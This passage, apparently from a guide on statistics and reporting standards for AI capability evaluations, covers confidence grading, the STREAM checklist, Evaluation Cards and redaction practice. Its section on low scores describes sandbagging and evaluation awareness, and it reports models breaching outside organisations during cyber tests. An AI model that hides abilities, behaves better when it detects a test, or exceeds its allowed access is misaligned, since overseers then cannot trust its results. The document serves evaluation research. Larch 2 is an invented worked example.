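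When items come in groups, the evaluator should multiply n by the design effect. With ten items per group and ρ = 0.3, this raises n from 369 to 1,365. Adding groups is usually better than enlarging them. In Qiu's data, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Detecting a difference between two models usually takes more items than estimating one score. Miller calculates that detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent items, under the favourable assumptions that both models answer the same questions and that there is no within-item variance. Many specialised safety benchmarks are far smaller, so their owners should publish the smallest difference each can reliably detect.

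Some researchers already plan this way. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), an experiment on AI agents that fix software bugs, set 10 percentage points in advance as the smallest effect of interest. It estimated the variances from two pilots, which it excluded from the final result. With 110 tasks and two attempts at each, it calculated a 91% chance of detecting a 10-point effect on both main measures, but only a 29% chance for a 5-point effect. A null result from this experiment would therefore be weak evidence against small effects. By contrast, *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, acknowledges that one of its tests has six trials when it would need about fifty to detect the human preference it looks for.

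Evaluators who cannot afford to run a full benchmark sometimes run part of it. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) used complete public results to find how large that part must be to show which of two agents would score higher on the whole benchmark. A partial run counted as sufficient if it gave the wrong answer in at most 5% of cases in either direction, covered every group of tasks in nearly all cases and left at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. An older version of SWE-bench did not meet the conditions even at 95%. No fixed percentage would work as a general rule, so an evaluator who runs a subset should justify its size for that benchmark and that decision.

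### Errors outside the interval

Confidence intervals cover only the sources of variation that the evaluator sampled. An error that affects every item or every run in the same way shifts the interval away from the true value without widening it. Examples include wrong answer keys, test items in the training data, weak elicitation, a biased AI grader, a prompt chosen because it happened to score well, and items that differ from the real task.

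The intervals around AISI's time horizons for cyberattack account for only some sources of uncertainty. AISI resamples the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and recalculates the horizon each time, which captures variation from both. But it timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If those estimates tend to be too long, every resample contains the same error. The suite also has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so resampling them can't show at what length the model would start to fail.

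Evaluators can include some hidden errors in the interval by deliberately varying the conditions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) does this for AI models that label tweets. It separates the variance due to the model, the task design, their interaction and repeated runs, and compares the total with the result of a sampling-only calculation. An evaluator could do the same with prompts. If scores from several reasonable prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the standard error for a single prompt is 2.8 points, the combined error is √(3² + 2.8²), or 4.1 points. This combined error applies to a claim about how the model performs with any reasonable prompt, while the error for a claim about one registered protocol stays at 2.8 points because the prompt is fixed.

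## Writing the confidence statement

Besides the confidence interval, a result needs a written judgement of how well all the evidence supports the conclusion, because a narrow interval can accompany low confidence. Suppose a model answers 600 of 2,000 chemistry questions correctly and the cut-off for concern is 50%. Its score is 30%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 32%, well below the cut-off. But the model refused 500 of the questions, and if it knew the answers to all of them, its score would be 55%. The evaluator also tried only one prompt, and the questions test textbook knowledge although the claim is about help in a laboratory. These problems don't widen the interval, but they leave little reason for confidence that the model is below the cut-off.

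An evaluator can also be highly confident in a conclusion when the interval is wide. If a model takes over a realistic test network in 9 of 10 attempts, the interval for its success rate runs from 60% to 98%. The evaluator can still be very confident that the model can take over such a network, because the logs show it doing so.

### Three established systems

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical researchers all have rules for writing such judgements. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015). It distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement, and analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. Instead of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", they would write that an attack is unlikely and then explain how good their evidence is. Under the directive,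 analysts should also name developments that would make them more or less certain. The directive gives each likelihood term a range of percentages but does not define the levels of confidence, which agencies have used inconsistently.

Under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels. Rating the two separately would help readers of AI evaluations, who might otherwise mistake agreement for strong evidence. Four question-and-answer tests may all suggest that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, but if nobody has watched a novice try, the evidence is limited however well the tests agree.

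The IPCC has its own likelihood scale, and some of its terms have different meanings from those in ICD 203:

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

A 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US intelligence community's scale (ICD 203) but "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale for climate science. Neither scale has enough low categories for catastrophic risks. The lowest category is 1–5% in ICD 203 and 0–1% in the IPCC's scale, so a one-in-200 chance of a pandemic and a one-in-a-million chance would get the same IPCC label.

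GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use, adds explicit reasons for each rating. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty and evidence from observational studies at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five kinds of problem, each of which has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

| GRADE's reason for lowering certainty | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
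| risk of bias | weak elicitation, refusals, an unchecked AI grader |
| inconsistency | two tests of the same ability give different answers |
| indirectness | questions about a task stand in for doing it |
| imprecision | the interval includes the cut-off |
| publication bias | the evaluator ran tests and left them out of the report |

The interval is only one of the five reasons on this list. GRADE also lets reviewers raise a rating, for example when the effect is large or when every plausible bias would have made it look smaller. This last reason applies to the model that took over the network nine times, since poor prompts would have reduced its successes.

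### How readers understand the words

In 1951, a report from the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, asked his staff, who had approved the phrase together, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A standard should require the numerical range beside each probability term every time it is used, because publishing a scale is not enough if readers have to look it up. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's terms on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning, and distinguished the terms better, when the sentence included the range, as in "very unlikely (less than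 10%)".

### What "very low" means in a model report

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" in July 2026 and that of Claude Opus 5.5 "low" in September. In the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), the rating refers to significantly harmful outcomes that the models' misaligned actions substantially enable. Anthropic excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, so the rating does not cover whether a terrorist could use the model. In the section that gives the rating, Anthropic does not assign a probability to "very low".

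It does compare the risk with that of earlier models, calling it "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already used the phrase "very low", finding a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from that summer's models. By Anthropic's account, the risk had risen since then, but the rating remained "very low" because the category was wide enough to include the increase.

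The difference between the two Opus cards doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is the more dangerous model, because the rating changed before its release, in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says only that the risk "remains" low. Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as covering all its models at the time of publication, which would include Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during such tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

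Anthropic raised one risk rating to express greater uncertainty, which is a change in confidence. In the same report, it kept the rating for automated AI research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become too easy, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. If each rating had separate entries for likelihood and confidence, readers could see which had changed.

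Anthropic's decision that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, would also have benefited from a confidence grade. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on automated biology tests. Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It judged Opus 5 the weaker model partly because of an experiment in which an AI model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed to do so in both of its runs. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the successful run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. Anthropic also saw Opus 5 waste hours on needless checks, which makes its judgment plausible, but reviewers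 using GRADE would still rate such evidence lower for imprecision.

The August Risk Report goes further than the cards by grading individual claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed. It bases this conclusion on four claims, two graded "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they could fail separately. If models behave well because they recognise tests, that would undermine both the assessment of current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones. A confidence statement should name any assumption that several pieces of evidence share.

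### Why a low score can mislead

A low score may come from refusals, weak elicitation, or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging is harder to detect than the other two because a model that hides an ability produces the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

Retraining is one way to tell whether a model lacks a skill or is hiding it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained language models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples, without the password, was often enough to restore the skill fully. If an evaluator did the same with a suspicious model and its chemistry score jumped, that would suggest the model already had the knowledge, because a few examples can't teach it much chemistry. The method needs access that developers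 rarely give outsiders, and the experiment used models that were trained to hide a skill, not models that had started hiding one on their own.

Another approach is to give the model a motive to underperform and see whether its score drops. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. OpenAI reports that the model answered 100% of the questions correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the versions without a motive to underperform.

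This is *evaluation awareness*, and it leaves two explanations for the good result. GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to underperform, or it may have performed well because it recognised the test. The other 48% of samples are some evidence for the first explanation, since the model must have answered nearly all of those correctly too. That evidence is limited because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

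Awareness of being evaluated can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being evaluated. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test that models recognise may therefore understate the rate in ordinary use. The effect on capability tests is less certain, because a model that recognises a test has no reason to do badly unless a low score serves its goals.

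Anthropic found elevated awareness in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models. The company's main countermeasure was to test the model in real software environments, with material from real working sessions. It judged that awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions, and its August Risk Report lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

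Evaluators can make such a judgement easier to check by splitting the results according to whether the model's reasoning mentions a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6 of 1,000 scenarios and mentions a test in 400. If all six cases are among the other 600, the rate there is 1%, compared with 0.6% overall. The report should give the higher figure as well and treat it as a likely underestimate, because the model may have recognised some of the 600 as tests without writing it down. An equal rate in both groups would be mildly reassuring but would not by itself justify raising the confidence grade, since the scenarios a model recognises may differ in other ways from those it doesn't.

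### A template

A confidence grade needs a definition that somebody could later check. One option is to define it as the probability that a well-funded outside team, with full access to the same snapshot, would reach the same conclusion:

| Grade | Probability of the same conclusion |
|---|---|
| high | at least 95% |
| moderate | 80–95% |
| low | 60–80% |

Below 60%, the evaluator should report the result as undecided. The grade describes confidence in the conclusion, not how dangerous the model is, so an evaluator can have high confidence that a model is dangerous. As in GRADE, a test that closely resembles the harmful act starts at "high" and loses one grade for each serious problem.

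The example below is for an invented model, Larch 2.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The 1 September snapshot of Larch 2, with standard security tools and reduced safeguards, takes over simulated, undefended office networks in fewer than 5% of attempts with 50 million tokens each. |
| Result | No successes on 60 different networks, one attempt each. The 95% upper bound is 4.9%. |
| Confidence | Low (60–80%). |
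| Reasons | Starts at high because the test closely resembles the attack. Down one grade because the model refused to continue in 4 attempts. Down another because it got further with each increase in budget. No reduction for evaluation awareness: the model mentioned a test in 21 attempts and got about as far in those as in the others. |
| Untested conditions | Defended networks, unknown software flaws, a human expert guiding the model, larger budgets. |
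| Dissent | One of three assessors would report "undecided", because a single success among the four refused attempts would raise the upper bound to 7.7%. |
| What would change the conclusion | Any success when the evaluator repeats the four attempts with safeguards fully removed. Four failures would raise the grade to moderate. |

The interval alone would have supported an unqualified "below 5%". The full statement shows that the conclusion depends heavily on four attempts. Repeating them before anyone relies on the conclusion would take little effort.

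The entry for dissent has precedents. In 2025, Anthropic published its pilot report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. In its 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that this risk was very low. This objection is about confidence, and readers could not have learned of it from the "very low" rating alone.

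Reviewers' independence and access affect how much weight their agreement deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, that it had redacted nothing, and that they had worked only from the company's internal report. A dissent entry should include the same details and record when nobody outside the developer looked at the evidence. It should also specify what the reviewers examined. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research and stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment, so its findings should not count as support for the "low" rating.

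The last entry lets readers revise a conclusion when circumstances change. According to the blog post on the Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap for eleven months. The company's assessment of that risk worsened. If an earlier statement had listed "a failure in the filters" as something that would change its conclusion, readers would have known at once which rating to doubt.

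### The objection from false precision

Some evaluators will object that a grade such as "moderate (80–95%)" presents a guess as a measurement. No table of past cases shows how often such conclusions hold up, and two careful assessors may choose different grades. A developer could also choose a flattering grade and point to the standard as proof of rigour.

If a report leaves out the confidence grade, a reader of "we conclude that the model does not cross the threshold" still has to guess how much to rely on that conclusion. Assessors can also learn to grade more consistently with one another. Mustafa and colleagues (2013) had reviewers rate the same medical evidence with and without GRADE, and agreement between two reviewers rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The written criteria made the ratings depend less on who gave them, though they did not guarantee that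 the ratings were correct.

Numerical probabilities can also carry real information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) took 888,328 forecasts of political events and rounded them to the broad categories that intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions were informative. However, those events resolved within months or a few years, and the forecasters learned how they had done. Nobody gets such feedback on the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so the objection would apply fully to a figure like 0.3% for that risk.

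Defining the grade by what an outside team would conclude avoids much of this difficulty, because repeat tests can show whether the grades were right. If outside teams repeated 40 of a developer's evaluations graded "high" and overturned ten, that developer's "high" would have meant 75%, not 95%. Building such a record would take years, and a repeat test can miss the same problems as the original. Until a record exists, readers should give more weight to the listed reasons than to the grade.

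## Reporting the evaluation

Readers need the details behind a confidence grade to judge it, and most have only the developer's model report, also called a system card or model card. Developers tend to write this report to a release deadline, with several in-house teams and outside firms supplying parts, so it can omit basic facts even when nobody intends to hide them. A reporting standard gives the writers a checklist and lets readers see what is missing.

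### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is probably the most detailed list of this kind for tests of dangerous capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, covers benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons, and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. A report gets half a point on a criterion if it includes everything in the minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further detail. A report that gives the size of an expert comparison group but not the experts' qualifications gets no points on that criterion, because the minimum requires both.

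Here is one criterion from each group:

| Group | Criteria in group | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | the score ranges, the reason for them, and whether the evaluator set them before the test |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | number of items the model attempted | for a partial test, the full number and how the evaluator chose the subset |
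| Elicitation | 3 | prompting, sampling, tools and harness | budget limits, temperature, and how the evaluator designed the prompts |
| Model performance | 3 | a measure of uncertainty beside the score | the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | number and qualifications of the people in the comparison | how the evaluator recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | what evidence would have changed the conclusion | whether the developer registered this in advance |

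No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Six of the nine in the second group are about graders, three for humans and three for AI models, and don't apply to multiple-choice tests, which need neither. Of the five baseline criteria, three apply only to tests with a human comparison and two only to tests without one.

The first group is included because readers can infer little about risk from a score until they know who might use the ability and for what. The report has to describe the actor, the kind of weapon and the skill the model would supply. It also has to include a sample question with an answer, often the quickest way to show how hard a test is. The sample question in STREAM asks for a laboratory protocol. STREAM blacks out the pathogen, the method and about 600 words of steps, but keeps the list of what an answer must cover, so readers can still see that the test requires a detailed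 procedure and not just a fact.

The criteria on test construction help readers judge whether a score reflects the model's ability or a quirk of the test. A model can sometimes pick the right option from clues in the wording, and researchers have found that some AI graders favour answers from their own model family. The elicitation criteria cover scores lowered by weak prompts or active safeguards. They also require evaluators to state whether the tested version is the one on sale and, if not, to estimate how much the two differ in ability.

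McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful performance figures in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, while the maximum matters because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer. The maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers can interpret it only if the report gives that number.

A human baseline helps readers interpret a score of 60%, but experts with little time and no reward may do badly, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The report therefore has to state how long the experts had, what they could consult and how the evaluator motivated them. Without a human baseline, the developer of a model below the frontier may compare it with a higher-scoring frontier model. However, McCaslin and colleagues warn that as the comparison models become more capable, such comparisons can hide a worrying absolute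 level of ability.

The last group covers how the results led to a decision. It includes two things that a purely technical record would leave out. One is how far performance might improve over the next three to six months. The other is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, because a verdict reached in an afternoon deserves less trust than the same verdict reached after two weeks.

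STREAM counts only what is in the model report. A report gets no credit, for example, for experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule makes reports longer, but it puts the evidence in one place, and readers do not have to guess whether the developer used the test in its published form.

The grade covers only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for describing a useless test, so a high grade is not evidence that the test was good or that the model is safe. Another concern is how much work the reporting takes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every criterion, found that a few sentences were enough for many of them, and supplied a three-page template, but timing real safety teams would give better evidence of the workload. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal for reporting formats, recommends studies that measure both the effort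 of reporting and how well readers understand the result, and STREAM needs such a study.

### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote where necessary. For Gemini, only one researcher did the first grading. The team sent its judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so the study does not show whether outsiders would grade the same way.

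| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The denominators differ because some criteria did not apply to every test. Reed and colleagues also recorded the best practice in any of the reports for each criterion. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight, at least one met it fully. A developer who copied the best example for each criterion would still have left 15 incomplete. Under STREAM, a report is open to independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion, so all three reports failed.

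No report even partly met any of the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission is the easiest to fix, because Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests and OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally. Each could have explained which combination of results would have raised the model's risk level.

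Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which required finding every correct option, so that comparison favors the model.

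The same difference between versions affected OpenAI's report. On the easier version of this virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the harder version, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI could hardly have said that it departed from that method. But OpenAI could still have explained how the easier format might limit the result, as it did when it changed the format of another test.

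These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared seven developers, found that Anthropic reported its chemical and biological tests in high detail and Google DeepMind in moderate detail, and found no such tests reported for DeepSeek's R1. Typical practice in spring 2025 was therefore probably worse than the study of these three reports suggests.

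There seems to be no comparable study of 2026 reports. GPT-6 Astra's system card gives the number of questions and the cut-off for each of its four main biology tests. For three of the tests, it also gives the number of experts the cut-off is based on. These details cover only a few of STREAM's criteria, so they can't establish whether reporting has improved overall.

STREAM also does not seem to have a published extension to another kind of risk, although McCaslin and colleagues expect one for cyberattack or AI self-improvement to be relatively straightforward. Most of the criteria would still apply, and STREAM already covers the reporting of tools, environment and success criteria for agent tests. A cyber version would also need a criterion on cheating, because the rule for counting cheating attempts can change a result as much as it changed METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Uplift trials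 fit STREAM's format less well. For these, McCaslin and colleagues point to CONSORT, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, and advise evaluators to explain how they chose the task and what it leaves out.

### Records that a program can read

Comparing thousands of test results requires software, which is difficult to use when every developer reports results in a different layout. Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, provides a common format for test results and a public repository. Converters turn the output of three widely used testing programs into this format. Each record has labelled fields for the score, the metric, the evaluator's relationship to the developer, and the settings, including temperature, maximum answer length, prompt template and reasoning. A record can also hold the result for each test item, so readers can calculate confidence intervals themselves.

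Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of this repository in 2026, adding information about benchmarks and models from other sources. Their software first works out which records belong together, because one source may write "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4", and one benchmark name may cover several tests. For example, they trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported for one part of MATH-500, a version of the benchmark. Matching names can also wrongly merge records, since "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot and "gpt-4" may refer to a different one. A standard should therefore keep the snapshot in a separate field.

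The cards then attach four signals to the results, each of which answers a question that came up repeatedly in interviews with evaluators and policy staff:

| Signal | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record have the basic settings for a rerun? | maximum answer length missing in 95.6% of cases, temperature in 93.9%; for agents, the plan and limits of the evaluation missing in all |
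| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description does the benchmark have? | 10.7% for the median benchmark |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | developers alone in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks |
| Comparability | Do set-ups or scores differ between reports? | scores more than 5% apart in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties |

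The 28 fields are not STREAM's 28 criteria. Every benchmark's records included a score, but none included a link to a registered protocol. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included none.

The signals are useful for finding gaps but too crude to certify a result. For an ordinary question-and-answer test, the reproducibility signal checks only temperature and maximum answer length, so a result can pass even if its prompt isn't reported. The comparability signal applies the same 5% limit to every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. If two laboratories each run a model once on the same 200 items, with a within-item variance of 0.09, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about one time in ten, even with identical set-ups. On a 30-question exam,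 they will differ by that much about half the time. A flag that compared the gap with the uncertainty in both scores would raise fewer false alarms.

Blank fields are also ambiguous. If the temperature is missing, the evaluator may have forgotten to record it, the model may not allow users to set it, or the developer may be keeping it secret. A machine-readable standard should make the evaluator choose between "not recorded", "not applicable" and "withheld". Reuel and colleagues could then count real omissions separately from harmless gaps.

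Evaluation Cards and STREAM also differ in strictness. Reuel and colleagues accept partial records and give no grades, because evaluators have seldom adopted earlier forms that they had to fill in by hand. Their software collects existing information, but it cannot recover a setting that nobody published. A sensible standard would accept partial records for ordinary benchmark scores and require the full list when a developer uses a result to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

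### Reports for people with different questions

A complete record may still lack the information a particular reader needs. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft numbered AI 200-2 and announced in August 2026, proposes a four-stage method by which an organisation designs an assessment around its own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The finished assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

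A hospital and a bank could use the method on the same model and produce quite different tests. Tailored tests suit a buyer but make results harder to compare, so they need a common record even more than standard benchmarks do. NIST invited comments on the draft until 6 October from people who carry out evaluations and from users of evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists and business decision-makers. Report format was not among the six topics on which it particularly sought views, but users could have raised it because the invitation covered any aspect of the draft.

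Reuel and colleagues display the same record in two ways for different readers. Researchers see a list of missing settings, and policy staff read in plain language that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. This is better than writing two reports, which could become inconsistent.

### Withholding detail in the open

Developers leave details out of evaluation reports for two main reasons. Some details would help an attacker, such as how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, how to carry out a critical step, or little-known facts about a specific pathogen. Because of similar risks in cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has experts review all its material before publication. Other details are commercially valuable, such as an elicitation method that a competitor could copy.

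Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for withholding sensitive information if it shares that information with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that party's statement about it. For example, a developer that keeps its elicitation method secret could have an institute confirm that the method followed good practice. The reader then relies on the institute's judgement, which is better than relying on the developer's alone.

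The two reasons for secrecy need different treatment. The developer and the public usually both benefit when a dangerous detail stays private, but their interests can conflict over a trade secret, because the same fact may be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging the risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing a person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings, that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Its sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators working inside the companies could publish, and that Anthropic's position had since appeared to soften. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, although it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to its models. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information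 and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Disclosing redactions is not enough, because edits can affect a report without removing any text. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of the Reuters article, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same. A list of the kinds of change OpenAI had made would have helped readers weigh that assurance.

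Naming the outside reviewer also matters. A reader learns very little from "shared with the US government", partly because only the participating companies will see the details of the government's testing framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An assessor who publishes separately from the developer is a better check. SecureBio did this with its assessment of GPT-5.5 before release and plans to do so again when transparency requires it.

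A report can therefore make each omission visible with five short entries:

- what is missing, and how much of it;
- whether the reason is danger, commercial value or protecting the test from leaks;
- who has seen the full version;
- what they concluded from it;
- whether the developer could edit or veto their statement.

A company could write, "We withhold the designs of 59 of 60 test networks so that later models cannot train on them. The Northgate Institute examined all 60 and found them realistic. We could not edit its statement." This gives sceptical readers someone to ask without revealing anything an attacker could use. If nobody outside the company has seen the withheld material, the company should say so in the entry.

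### A sample record

The record below completes the report on Larch 2, the invented model from the confidence template. Its last column shows whether a reader needs each field to interpret the result, repeat the test or make a decision. Someone deciding on a release could read only the rows marked "decision". A second laboratory would need every row marked "repetition" and the full protocol.

The developer's registered rule allows the agent's release only if the upper bound is below 5% and the evaluators have at least moderate confidence in the result. The upper bound is 4.9%, but the evaluators graded their confidence as low, so the outcome is "undecided" and the release has to wait.

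| Field | Entry | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Larch 2 takes over simulated, undefended office networks in fewer than 5% of attempts. | interpretation, decision |
| Risk and actor | Cyber offence by an untrained person who gives one instruction. | interpretation |
| Decision rule | "Below" requires a 95% upper bound under 5% and at least moderate confidence. If undecided, release waits. Registered 3 September, before testing. | decision |
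| Evaluator | The developer's own safety team. | interpretation, decision |
| Model | Snapshot of 1 September, the version planned for release. | interpretation, repetition, decision |
| Safeguards | Reduced: filters off, refusal training weakened. Refusals in 4 attempts. | interpretation, repetition |
| Benchmark | OfficeNet 2.1, all 60 networks, 20 machines each, publicly known flaws only. One sample network in annex A. | interpretation, repetition |
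| Harness | Version 3.2, with standard security tools and no internet. Code and container image available to authorised laboratories. | repetition |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, full prompt in annex A. | repetition |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, no time limit. | interpretation, repetition |
| Scoring | One attempt per network. A program checks for administrator control. No partial credit. | interpretation, repetition |
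| Cheating | An AI model searched all 60 transcripts and people read 15. No cases found. | interpretation |
| Result | 0 of 60. 95% upper bound: 4.9%. | interpretation, decision |
| Other budgets | Also 0 of 60 at 2.5 and at 10 million tokens. Average machines reached: 3 at 2.5 million, 6 at 10 million, 9 at 50 million. | interpretation |
| Human baseline | Three professional testers, paid by the hour, took over 5 of 6 networks chosen at random. Median time: 7 hours. | interpretation |
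| Confidence | Low (60–80%). Repeating the four refused attempts could raise or overturn it. | decision |
| Outcome | Undecided. | decision |
| Time for review | 9 days from final result to decision. | decision |
| Outside repetition | None yet. | interpretation, decision |
| Withheld | Designs of 59 networks, to prevent leaks into training data; seen by the Northgate Institute, which found them realistic. Method of weakening refusals, because it would help attackers; seen by nobody outside the company. | interpretation, repetition, decision |
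| Raw data | Transcripts and final states of all networks, kept for five years. | repetition |
| Expiry | 1 March, or earlier if a new harness reaches more machines. | decision |

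## Comparing one version with the next

The record on Larch 2 expires on 1 March, and the developer may be selling Larch 3 by then. If Larch 3 scores higher, the cause could be a change in the model, the benchmark, the protocol or the statistical analysis. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, but 53 on version 4.3, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index.

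The remedy depends on what changed, and only some remedies need access to the old model:

| What changed | How to connect the scores | New trials with the old model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | run both versions on the same benchmark with the same protocol | only if no matching results exist |
| Answer key | mark the saved answers again | no |
| Benchmark items | compare both models on the unchanged items, then run the old model on the new ones | yes, for the new items |
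| Protocol | run the old model with both protocols | yes |
| Statistical analysis | recalculate both scores from the saved results | no |

An evaluator should change one of these at a time. If several have to change together, the evaluator can test a shared set of models or items under the old and new conditions side by side, in what is called a *bridging run*.

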